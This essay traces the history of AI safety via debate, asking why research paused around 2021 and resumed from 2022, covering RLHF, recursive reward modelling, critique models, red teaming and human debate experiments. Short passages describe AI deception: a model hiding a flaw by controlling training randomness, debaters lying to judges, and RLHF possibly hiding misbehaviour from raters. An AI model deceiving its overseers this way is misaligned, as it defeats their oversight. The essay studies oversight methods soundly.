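Barnes is the clearest case of a researcher who changed subjects because of the obfuscated arguments problem, though she stayed at the same company. The evidence suggests that the problem was not why Christiano changed jobs. He had long meant to return to theory, and would have left earlier if Irving had not left. The problem may have influenced what he worked on at ARC, since he and Barnes had concluded that the next step was better suited to theory or machine learning than to human experiments.

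Irving's departure probably did more damage than the loss of one researcher would suggest. It left the experiments to Barnes and Christiano, who studied debate mainly to learn about amplification and so had good reason to stop once new rules no longer helped. Irving took debate more seriously as a training method and might have argued for continuing, but by then he was working for another company.

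The timing also meant that the people best placed to run the follow-up test Barnes wanted were busy with other work. They knew the debate rules, had seen which tricks worked, and could train honest debaters. But in spring 2021 Barnes was doing general strategy work, Christiano was alone at ARC, and Irving was at DeepMind preparing language models for debate. Other researchers could read the published rules and examples, but they would have had to recruit and train their own debaters.

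Colleagues also shared much of the thinking behind debate in conversation. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that he only looked as if he had predicted the importance of AI safety early. When he arrived at OpenAI, Amodei and Christiano already had well-developed ideas about safety and where machine learning was going, and he built on them. Chelsea Voss's contribution to cross-examination also came about through a conversation that Christiano happened to have. Such exchanges were much less likely after the group split up.

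OpenAI still had alignment researchers. One commenter in the *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* thread wondered what alignment research was left at the company. Christiano said in his question-and-answer session that his old team still existed under Jan Leike, who had recently joined, and that OpenAI now had other groups doing similar work. Christiano had spent much of his time there building a team to apply the best available methods to the most advanced models, and he thought such teams did a great deal of good. A team with that purpose could continue its work without using debate, especially while it had another method that already improved its models.

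The timing of the departures is consistent with the end of OpenAI's experiments, and the departures help explain why nobody followed those experiments up. They explain the rest of the lull less well. Kovařík's academic work had paused in 2019, and most of the people who wrote about debate on the forums had never worked at OpenAI. Irving's case fits this explanation least well, because he still wanted to build debate and had moved to a laboratory that could train large language models, but in July 2022 he told Filan that he hadn't yet implemented the full system.

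## Whether training from human feedback displaced debate

RLHF probably delayed debate more than it replaced it. Irving and Christiano both saw RLHF as the first stage of a plan that led to debate or amplification, and this stage took them much longer than they had expected. RLHF also produced models that customers wanted, and some of OpenAI's alignment researchers switched to building them. When OpenAI turned to AI-assisted supervision, its alignment team had a new leader, Jan Leike, who preferred a method closely related to debate.

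### How RLHF works

RLHF turns people's opinions of a model's answers into a score that the model can learn to raise. For a language model, the usual steps are:

1. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person says which is better.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number.
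4. The language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

People compare answers instead of grading them because grades vary so much from person to person. Two people may give the same summary 5 and 7 out of 10 and still agree that it beats another one. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

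1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The reward model saves people a lot of time because it can score answers that nobody has read. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) wrote that training InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, took about 50,000 human comparisons and about 300,000 episodes. In each episode, the model answered a prompt and received a score. Leike pointed out that 300,000 episodes were few enough for people to have labelled them all by hand.

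The scores are only reliable for answers similar to those people have compared, so a model that chases them too hard will find answers that score well and are bad. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = *r* − *β* × ln(*p*_new / *p*_old)

Here *p*_new and *p*_old are the probabilities that the tuned and original models assign to this answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times more likely loses about 0.69 points.

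None of this helps if the person in step 2 can't tell which answer is better. Debate was meant to deal with that case.

### A verdict in place of a rating

Debate training needs most of the same parts:

| | RLHF | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the person reads | Separate answers to one prompt | An exchange between two debaters |
| What the person decides | Which answer is better | Who won |
| What the reward model predicts | The preference | The verdict |
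| What earns the model a reward | An answer that people like | Beating a copy of itself |

The 2018 debate proposal already included a reward model, in the form of a model that learned to predict the judge's decisions. A laboratory therefore has to be able to train a language model on human preferences before it can train one to debate.

Working RLHF gives researchers the tools to try debate, but debate adds problems they would still have to solve. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed, at least for a while, as the language model improves. In debate, the opponent improves too, so an argument that won earlier in training may lose later. A debater also has to learn which of its statements won the debate, perhaps many turns before the verdict, and the reward model has to evaluate a whole argument.

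### OpenAI's papers from 2019 to 2022

In a 2023 defence of his work on RLHF, Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI systems on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He considered starting with feedback generated by an algorithm, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more persuasive. They used it in 2017 to train systems on simple tasks such as Atari games. Leike, who worked on the project from DeepMind, had thought the method reasonably likely to fail.

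Human feedback was harder to apply to language. Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford tried a prototype in mid-2017 with an older kind of network, but the results didn't justify scaling it up. Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time and started a larger team in 2018 to tune language models. Four papers followed, and the table's third column lists authors who also contributed to the debate work.

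| Year | What the model learned to do | Authors from the debate work | Connection with debate or amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Continue text in a given style and summarise articles | Amodei, Christiano, Irving | Cites both as longer-term reasons to work on language |
| 2020 | Summarise posts from the website Reddit | Amodei, Christiano, Ouyang, Voss | Suggests having AI systems help people evaluate harder tasks |
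| 2021 | Summarise whole books | Christiano, Ouyang | Splits the task into parts, as amplification does |
| 2022 | Follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Askell, Christiano, Ouyang | Describes RLHF as a building block for both |

The team began with summaries because, Irving told Filan, they thought a rater would need only the article and the summary. This turned out to be wrong. A good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and in one dataset many summaries converted currencies using figures from another web page. Raters lacked facts they needed even for this simple task, which later became one of Irving's reasons for working on quotations.

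Leike considered the 2020 paper the first convincing evidence that RLHF works on language models and that a model can learn a goal as vague as "a good summary". Christiano thought the paper had developed RLHF far enough for OpenAI to use it in products.

The book summaries went a step further towards scalable oversight. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Checking the final summary against the full text would take a rater many hours, but as OpenAI later explained, people can evaluate it much more easily with summaries of the chapters. The project was thus a small working example of what amplification was supposed to do, built with RLHF. OpenAI published it in September 2021, when hardly anyone was posting about debate.

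InstructGPT had the largest practical effect. Leike wrote that it raised people's ratings as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have, and that he would have been amazed by an effect equivalent to making it five times larger. None of the four projects had two models argue before a judge.

### How RLHF could have crowded debate out

RLHF could most easily have displaced debate if debate researchers moved to work on it. Ouyang worked on the human debate experiments in 2019 and was later the first author of the InstructGPT paper. After the 2020 work on summarization, some of Christiano's team began applying RLHF to products under Ryan Lowe, and they eventually became a separate team. Any of them could in principle have worked on debate instead, though nobody has said that they wanted to.

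RLHF also gave researchers a better way to measure progress. Leike argued that many problems become much easier once researchers have a working system and a way to measure whether each change improves it. With InstructGPT, they could vary the data or the training method and see whether people preferred the result. He complained that conceptual alignment work had no such measure and relied on the opinions of other researchers, who mostly disagreed. The human debate experiments had a similar weakness. The team could tell when a particular debate had gone wrong, but it never published a success rate that could show whether a new rule helped. A researcher choosing between the two projects in 2021 would therefore have had good reason to choose RLHF.

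Competition for computing power is a much weaker explanation. Debates between people need almost none, so RLHF can't have ended those experiments by using it up. OpenAI reported that tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. People's time might have been harder to spare, but judging a physics debate takes different skills from comparing summaries, and the debate team recruited and screened its own judges.

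People disagree about how much commercial appeal RLHF had. In 2023 Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. A commenter objected that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant anyone could easily use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

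OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about seven months after forum posts on debate had picked up again, so the rush that followed its release can't have caused the lull. OpenAI's earlier product work fits the dates better. It had begun before Christiano left in January 2021, and OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022. Debate was quiet on the forums for most of that time.

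Some critics made the subtler charge that RLHF covers up problems. They argued that a model trained to please its raters stops misbehaving visibly, so its developers lose the motivation to look for a deeper solution. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or deliberately train models with a weak supervisor and have a stronger one check the results. He also thought that without RLHF, developers would try "a thousand other hacks" before turning to anything deeper. His reply is a good answer to the claim that RLHF makes problems impossible to study, but a weaker one to the concern that a company with a satisfactory product won't pay anyone to study them.

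### How RLHF could have been the first stage

Christiano wrote that he had planned to get RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and to build a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He estimated that both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. Counted from mid-2017, that would put the first step near the end of 2019 and the second in early 2021. He also wrote that Irving was keen to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate.

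He gave three reasons for doing things in this order:

- Most researchers won't work on a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has built, especially while models have plenty of ordinary faults.
- The more ambitious methods use the same ingredients as RLHF, above all a reward learned from a supervisor whose time is expensive. He thought that debate in particular could plausibly align systems somewhat more capable than people, and that it would build directly on RLHF.
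- Getting a method to work in practice teaches researchers how to build the next one. Christiano thought critics such as Yudkowsky were too quick to dismiss complicated plans as unworkable, when researchers could reach many of them in small steps.

This account makes the quiet years much less puzzling. If the first stage ran a year or two late, the later stages would be late too, even if no one had lost interest in them.

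Christiano had a reason to give this account, since he was answering people who thought his RLHF work had done more harm than good. But the main points don't depend on his memory. The 2018 debate paper already relied on a learned judge, and its three authors all worked on the 2019 RLHF paper.

However, the plan doesn't explain why the human experiments stopped. Researchers ran those to avoid waiting for better machine learning, so a delay to the first stage should have made the experiments more useful.

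### A new leader and a different second stage

Leike worked on RLHF and recursive reward modelling at DeepMind for four years before he joined OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). Recursive reward modelling first trains AI systems on tasks that people can judge. Those systems then help people evaluate systems that do harder tasks, and the process can repeat with still harder tasks. In Leike's example in a forum comment, one system proposes a plan and a second names its greatest weakness. A person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan accordingly.

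Leike noted that this looks a lot like debate. If the person can only accept or reject the plan, the two systems have opposing objectives. But the person is more closely involved than in the 2018 design, the judgement needn't be win or lose, and the task needn't be text. The second system also assists the evaluator and doesn't have to defend an answer of its own.

He never presented RLHF as enough. In March 2022 he published an essay on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, about why AI-assisted feedback excited him, with a section headed "Reinforcement learning from human feedback won't scale". Five months later, Leike, Schulman and Wu (2022), in *Our approach to alignment research*, set out OpenAI's plan in three parts:

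1. Train AI systems with human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate other systems.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

Jan Leike and his colleagues at OpenAI expected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be insufficient for very capable systems, but called it a core building block for the methods they were most excited about, which were recursive reward modelling, debate and amplification. They based their main work on recursive reward modelling. Leike later told 80,000 Hours that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale".

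By Leike's reasoning, debate would have been unnecessary if people could evaluate AI systems' work well enough on their own. He thought evaluating work was generally easier than producing it. His favourite evidence included papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing one typically takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12 in total, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. He wrote in another comment that if people could reliably reject every bad piece of alignment research by reviewing it, RLHF would in principle be enough to train a useful AI alignment researcher. He thought they probably couldn't, so they would need AI help with evaluation.

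An agreement rate of 77% is weaker support than it may seem, because conferences reject most submissions. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of submissions at random would agree about 62% of the time. The rate also does not show that reviewers could catch an author who was trying to fool them, which is the problem debate is meant to address. Leike accepted that deliberately deceptive work might be much harder to evaluate. He gave the example of an AI system that hides a flaw in another model by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it.

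The obfuscated arguments problem doesn't seem to have deterred Leike. He argued that a supervisor can reject any claim that nobody can justify. If a model writes code that relies on a hunch that some number is prime, an AI assistant can point out that there is no evidence, and the supervisor can reject the code whether or not the hunch is right. Leike admitted that this wastes some of the model's knowledge, and that the safe alternative may be far less efficient. He could accept this because he wanted only enough reliable work to make progress on alignment, whereas Barnes and Christiano had hoped to draw on all of a model's knowledge.

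In 2023 he wrote that he didn't understand why the problem had changed so many people's minds. In the same exchange, Christiano doubted that it had played a major part in most people's choice of research.

If anything replaced debate at OpenAI after early 2021, recursive reward modelling is a better candidate than RLHF. It shared debate's purpose and used the same kind of criticism, and the head of the team had helped develop it. OpenAI's 2022 critique-writing models came out of this work.

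### What Irving was building at DeepMind

Much of the work that Irving described to Filan in July 2022 as building towards debate was RLHF with something added.

Irving had come to language models because of debate and similar ideas. He, Christiano and Amodei had worked out several safety methods on paper and in toy models. All of these methods involved people and machines talking through a problem, so at some point the three had to try them in actual language. Irving also argued that aligning an AI system at any task will need language, since people explain what they want in words, so a researcher who also picks language as the task has one less thing to build.

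GopherCite, which DeepMind built on its language model Gopher, added evidence that a judge could check:

1. The model receives a question and runs a Google search.
2. It reads a page from the results and writes a short answer.
3. It copies a passage from the page, word for word, to support the answer.
4. People judge whether the answer is plausible and whether the passage supports it.
5. A reward model learns these judgements, and the language model trains against it.

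Irving's example was the question of how long George Washington lived. Asking a rater whether a bare number is correct makes little sense, but almost anyone can check the number against a quoted sentence, and a debate could end with that quote.

When the model had to answer every question, raters found 80% of its answers plausible and supported on one standard question set, and 67% on part of a harder set. It could also use the reward model to decline questions it was likely to answer badly.

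These percentages don't measure truth. Filan objected that the training rewards a model for finding whichever passage makes its answer sound best, and that an answer can be plausible and supported but still false. Irving agreed that one quotation is never enough. The plan was to let models give several quotations and respond to each other's, as part of the larger goal of adversarial debate. GopherCite was therefore a step toward debate, which was meant to fix its main weakness.

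Red teaming provided the adversary by having one model look for questions that make another misbehave. DeepMind's researchers used Gopher to attack Gopher, partly because the attacker and target would then have about the same abilities, as in debate. A classifier flagged bad replies. It didn't have to be very accurate because people could check whatever it flagged, so false alarms mattered less than misses.

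The researchers also trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which directly tested how much of RLHF carries over to a contest between models. They reused the code they had written for human preferences, but rewarded the attacker for making the target fail instead of for pleasing a person. Irving thought that, apart from the new reward, the code had needed only a little tuning. He called the result a very primitive first example of debate's self-play, and said it had worked on the first try. But the target stayed frozen while the attacker learned, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of self-play, which is that both sides keep changing.

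Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented in September 2022, combined several of these pieces. People rated its replies and tried to trick it into breaking a list of rules. It could quote web pages to support factual claims, and it held conversations of several turns, which debaters would have to do. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that Sparrow had become fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions, but that after the team trained it on some poetry, it was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism". The story suggests why he never regarded RLHF as the end goal. He has remained more sceptical than many people at AI companies that good behaviour learned on one kind of task will carry over to a very different one.

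This work also taught the team how to help people make useful judgements, and debate judges would need much the same help. Irving said that quality improved with each round of discussion with raters, and that writing good instructions was a research problem. The instructions could become so long that nobody could remember them, so he imagined a model quoting the relevant part to the rater. He was hiring a cognitive scientist for this kind of work.

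### Telling the two readings apart

Plans from before the lull support the view that RLHF was a first stage, at least in Irving and Christiano's intentions.

Records of how people spent their time would be better evidence than stated plans, because people can sincerely plan to work on debate and still be moved to a more urgent project, but no such records are public. Author lists show that the same people worked on debate and on training from human feedback, but not whether work on one reduced work on the other. The dates suggest that the two could coexist for some time. Christiano co-wrote the summarisation paper of September 2020 and the report on obfuscated arguments that December, and forum discussion of debate as a safety method was also at its busiest in 2020.

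If RLHF was the first stage of a plan leading to debate, researchers should have moved on to the next stage once it worked. Researchers at DeepMind did, though explicit work on debate appeared only in late 2023. Those at OpenAI moved on to book summaries and AI-written critiques, which were later stages of a plan for scalable oversight but not of a plan for debate. DeepMind's record therefore fits the original plan better than OpenAI's does.

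Unpublished work makes this harder to judge. In the 2023 exchange, Leike wrote that many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic about versions of debate, and that most of those working on it recently didn't post much on the forums. The person who had asked him about the decline suggested that outsiders might not have worked on debate because they thought the laboratories were already handling it. Christiano thought it made sense for people outside the laboratories to give such methods less attention, since the work benefits so much from large models. RLHF may have added to this effect by making large models and teams of paid raters a requirement for entering the field.

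No participant has described wanting to work on debate and having to work on RLHF instead, which would be the strongest evidence for displacement. Barnes said her team moved on because of the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Christiano left to do theory. Irving's case comes closest, since he spent years at DeepMind on RLHF and related tools without producing a full debate system, but he says he was building those tools for debate.

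## Whether language models were too weak to debate

Language models in 2020 were almost certainly too weak to argue in the way the 2018 debate proposal required, which helps explain why researchers did so little work with AI debaters. But models kept improving, so their weakness can't explain why work on debate fell in 2021. OpenAI's experiments with human debaters also didn't need capable models.

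### The debater's job

A debater in the 2018 proposal needs four abilities:

1. It knows the right answer, or at least knows much more about the question than the judge does.
2. It can find the error in its opponent's argument.
3. It can explain that error so that a layperson can follow.
4. It can go on doing this as the opponent comes up with new replies.

One of OpenAI's early trials with people shows why the fourth ability matters. Irving and Askell published the transcript in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Two people debated how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logic circuit output "true". Both knew the subject and believed the time needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, *N*. One of them had to lie by arguing that a known algorithm takes only about *N*² steps.

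The honest debater knew there was no such algorithm. But saying so would have left the judge with one expert's word against another's, so the honest debater asked for the exact operation the algorithm repeats. The operation the liar gave broke the rule of quantum mechanics that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. The liar replied that it did obey the rule, and the honest debater worked through a case where the total wasn't one. The liar then said that a measurement after each step corrected the total, and the honest debater answered that the rule has to hold before the measurement too.

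Every judge picked the honest debater. A debater who could make the first objection but not answer the two replies would have left the dishonest opponent with the last word.

### What models could do by 2020

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, wrote in 2019 that real debates in natural language were "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems". They wrote this well before the lull, so they weren't trying to excuse it.

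Irving and Askell saw the weakness of models as a reason to start with debates between people. Debate could fail because the machine learning didn't work or because people were poor judges, and a debate between people tests only the second possibility. They expected the algorithms to change but not the judges, so they thought lessons about judging would carry over at least in part.

To make such debates resemble debates between AI systems, the researchers set several conditions. The debaters should know more than the judge but not have enough space to give a complete proof. The judge should be able to check some facts. Liars also shouldn't give themselves away through their tone of voice or by taking longer to answer, since an AI system might do neither.

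The first of the four abilities had become less of an obstacle by 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. In April 2021 Barnes told Filan about two ways to train a debater. One was to start from scratch, with the model learning about the world only from people's verdicts on its claims, which would be very inefficient. The other was to start with a model like GPT-3, which already knew a great deal, and train it to debate so that it would tell people what it knew. She didn't say that anyone had tried this.

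At least one machine could take part in a debate. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) mentions IBM's Project Debater, a system that debated people in ordinary language and could rebut their arguments. But OpenAI's group needed something harder, a contest between two copies of a model in which the truth tends to win.

### OpenAI's study of self-critiquing models

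The best evidence on what models could do in 2022 comes from Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, who tested whether a model's criticisms could help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary had to cover one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary gave the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. A useful criticism is that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft.

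The model learned to imitate summaries, criticisms and corrected summaries written by people. It also learned to predict whether a summary had a flaw and whether a criticism was helpful. Because a single model learned all these tasks, any knowledge available for writing summaries should also be available for criticising them.

In the main experiment, people had to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from the model and could adopt or edit them. The summaries were written by the model, by people doing their honest best, or by people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

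People who see eight criticisms may write down more of them just because they accept bad ones. The flaws that writers planted in their summaries guard against this, because the researchers know what there was to find. The writers also judged whether each of the other criticisms of their summaries was valid.

| | Without the model's criticisms | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
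| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that the author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary with a planted flaw | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The increase in planted flaws found is about two and a half times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, which suggests people weren't simply accepting whatever the model wrote. Even with the model's help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws. Much of the extra criticism elsewhere concerned minor faults. People also still wrote considerably more helpful criticisms than the model did.

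This is good evidence that models in 2022 had some of the second and third abilities, since they could find errors and explain them well enough for a person to recognise them. The study doesn't test the fourth, because nobody defended the summary and the critic gained nothing by persuading the reader. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading criticism of a good summary may look just like a sound criticism of a bad one. A debate would let the other side answer the misleading criticism, but it would also reward the critic for making it convincing.

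The task was also easy. People needed at most about ten minutes for it, whereas debate is meant for questions that people can't settle without help.

### How model size changed the results

Saunders and colleagues compared five models, ranking their strength by how well each predicted the human-written training examples. Stronger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries. The opposite could easily have happened, because stronger models also write better summaries, with fewer and subtler flaws, but their ability to criticise improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest.

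The stronger models could also use criticism to improve their summaries, while the weakest could not. But even for strong models, choosing the best of several rewrites made without criticism seemed to work at least as well as rewriting in response to a criticism.

Saunders and colleagues thought that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible", and that researchers could now run experiments on debate and similar methods. Their view is the most direct support for the idea that debate research was on hold until models improved. The timing also fits, since the study appeared in June 2022, about two months after forum posts on debate picked up.

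But the study can't show when models crossed the threshold. It didn't match its five models to earlier ones such as GPT-3, and helpfulness rose with no obvious jump. A model trained in the style of InstructGPT wrote surprisingly helpful criticisms without any training for the task. OpenAI's customers had InstructGPT by January 2022, so a version of this experiment may have been possible somewhat earlier. The full version would still have been hard for an outsider to run, because it took large models, several rounds of training and tens of thousands of examples from people.

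### Flaws a model detects but doesn't explain

Debate also depends on whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. Saunders and colleagues measured this as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. It gives each answer a score for how likely it is to contain a flaw, and the researchers pick the answer with the better score.
3. Separately, the model writes a criticism of each answer. A person decides whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers pick the answer with the less serious one.
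4. People compare the quality of the two picks.

If choosing answers by the score works better than choosing them by the criticisms, the model has detected something that its criticisms leave out. This happened with the summaries. Stronger models were better at both detecting flaws and explaining them, but the gap between the two was about the same as in weaker models.

The gap also appeared on small satisfiability problems, but on adding six-digit numbers and on multiple-choice reading questions, using criticisms to pick answers worked better than using the scores. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task, and expected it to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

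The score might depend on clues that have little to do with flaws, so the gap doesn't have to mean that the model is aware of a particular flaw and fails to mention it. For example, a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary has a mistake somewhere. That guess could well be right, but it would be useless in a debate, where the debater has to say what the mistake is. Similarly, Barnes was fairly sure that the Bernoulli argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

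Debate training might narrow the gap, because it rewards a model for putting what it has noticed into words. The models in this study learned only by imitating people, so their training did little to encourage criticisms that no person would have written. If the gap remained after debate training, stronger models alone wouldn't solve the problem.

### People could play the debaters

The main objection to blaming weak models is that OpenAI's human experiments didn't need strong ones. Barnes and colleagues described their human debaters as "stand-ins for highly capable ML systems". They planned to keep improving the rules until they had either a form of debate that nobody could break or a clear problem that showed why debate fails on some questions. Either result would have been useful, and neither depended on how well GPT-3 could argue.

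Small trials with people could expose faults in the design. In an early debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who watched the whole debate sided with the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so couldn't correct it. In the next debate, about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions.

Other researchers also used human debaters in all four sets of debate-like experiments on realistic material that Saunders and colleagues list for 2020 to 2022. These covered film reviews, physics problems and reading comprehension, and had mixed results. The most recent was the reading-comprehension experiment that Bowman posted about in April 2022. It was the first academic experiment after the gap, and it didn't depend on better AI debaters either. The New York University group was still using human debaters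 in November 2023.

Researchers could study simpler questions without language models or human debaters. The 2018 experiment did this with handwritten digits, and in 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues trained models on toy tasks in prover-verifier games, in which one model tries to convince another that an answer is right.

Forum discussion of debate peaked in the second half of 2020, after GPT-3 appeared, and then fell. If weak models had been holding debate back, interest should have grown as models improved. Weak models could have kept experiments with AI debaters rare from 2018 onwards, but something else must have changed in early 2021 to reduce discussion.

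### What people couldn't settle

The best reply to this objection is that by the end of 2020, the most important open questions were about models. Irving and Askell had partly anticipated this. They wanted to know how well people judge when the debaters argue as well as possible, but human debaters may be far from that standard. An expert may have spent a whole career explaining things truthfully and have no practice at building a consistent lie, so the honest side may win only because the liar was inexperienced.

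The obfuscated arguments problem made this more pressing. According to Barnes and Christiano, the problem arises when an argument's structure differs greatly from the debater's concepts. If the two match well, the debater can find the flaw. A physicist's difficulties with an argument about icebergs are therefore weak evidence about which flaws a neural network would find. Researchers would have to test a network, and in 2020 no available model was likely to understand the physics problems well enough.

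Barnes and Christiano recommended machine-learning experiments or theory only for the question of when to trust what a model has generalised from its training data. They didn't say that all further research on debate had to wait for better models.

The reply explains why further rule changes had become less attractive, but it doesn't account for two facts. The follow-up test Barnes wanted needed only people, and the team turned to imitative generalisation, which would have required models at least as capable as those needed for debate. That would have been an odd choice if weak models had been the main obstacle, unless the researchers planned to work mostly on theory.

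Irving didn't blame weak models in 2022 either. He told Filan that long debates with many rounds would "take a little while more".

### Sustained argument in 2026

Four years later, in his August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that models still couldn't sustain a debate. When they reason back and forth in even a slightly adversarial way, he said, they "can't get beyond a couple of turns". People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. Irving said that the models' accuracy decays, so the exchange breaks down after a few steps.

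The table shows how quickly this could happen. It gives the chance that a debater gets through a whole debate without a mistake, assuming each turn has the same probability of being sound, whatever happened in earlier turns.

| Chance that a turn is sound | 2 turns | 10 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

These figures are only illustrative. Real debaters can slow the decline by noticing and correcting their mistakes, while a good opponent would look for mistakes and exploit them. But the figures show how a model could seem competent in a single exchange and still do very badly in a long debate.

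Irving gave no figures and didn't say which models or experiments he meant. His years at the UK's AI Security Institute put him in a good position to know, but he also had a reason to stress the point. Resolution is relying heavily on theory, and he argued that current experiments provide too little evidence about far more capable systems. A stronger test would be to give different models the same questions and the same judge, and measure how accurate their claims are after each turn.

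In the same interview, he called models "incredibly good at software engineering", even though that also takes many steps. One difference is that a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a debater may get no such check until the verdict. Irving made a similar distinction when he said that models are better at tasks with verifiable results than at fuzzier ones.

Researchers at Anthropic had run into the same limit by 2023. In their early attempts at debate, models failed to engage with their opponents and weren't coherent enough to sustain several rounds. The researchers then used a version in which each debater made a single statement without seeing the other's.

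If Irving is right, work on debate revived in 2022 even though models were still too weak for the original proposal. At most, they had become good enough for cut-down versions of it, such as a single criticism or a pair of opening statements. That smaller improvement could still explain the revival, and it fits the 2022 critique study well. If so, researchers should be careful about applying results from short debates to long ones, because a short debate may end before questioning exposes a lie.

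Training on short exchanges could even teach bad habits. Irving gave the example of a Go program that trains against one weak opponent, learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Self-play is supposed to prevent this, but it can't teach a debater to withstand long questioning if neither copy of the model can keep the questioning going.

A single round of criticism was useful well before long debates were possible. In 2022 Irving told Filan he was fairly confident that models would criticise themselves, but less sure about the other details of debate. By 2026 he believed, though he said he didn't know for certain, that AI companies had been training models against their own criticism since OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering.

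## How debate experiments resumed from 2022 and what their timing shows

Debate experiments resumed in April 2022 at New York University, with people playing the debaters. The first two studies found no benefit. Positive results followed in November 2023 with human debaters and in February 2024 with language models on both sides.

The order of events gives a rough test of the proposed causes of the lull. If obfuscated arguments had blocked the work, it should have restarted after somebody found an answer to them. If weak models had blocked it, the first new studies should have used AI debaters. If the field was mainly short of people, work should have restarted when new researchers took it up, whatever the state of theory or models.

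### Two negative results in 2022

Both 2022 studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. A group at New York University had built it so that people couldn't find the answers by skimming. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some humans. The right answer is that it must deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one differs only in replacing the masters with bounty hunters.

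In the first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers who read the stories. Each writer argued for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters and added up to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a bigger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question, during which they could search the story. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some also saw both the quotations and the arguments.

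The accuracy figures below are ranges, because the team had picked the wrong answers in different ways and reported each group of questions separately.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The workers were helped by quotations but not by arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of those who replied said they distrusted the arguments and had ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need a second turn, since their writers had never seen the opposing argument and couldn't point out its faults.

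Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this six months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They paid writers to rebut the existing arguments and selected 16 judges who had done well in a pilot. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant. When the team changed the scoring so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges gave wrong answers 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without.

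A more likely reason than bad writing is that the judges could look at the story themselves. If a judge can learn about as much from a minute or two of searching as from the debaters, the judge has little reason to rely on them. Two people graded a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and the average was above 7 out of 10, so the writing probably wasn't the problem.

### The New York University and Anthropic agenda

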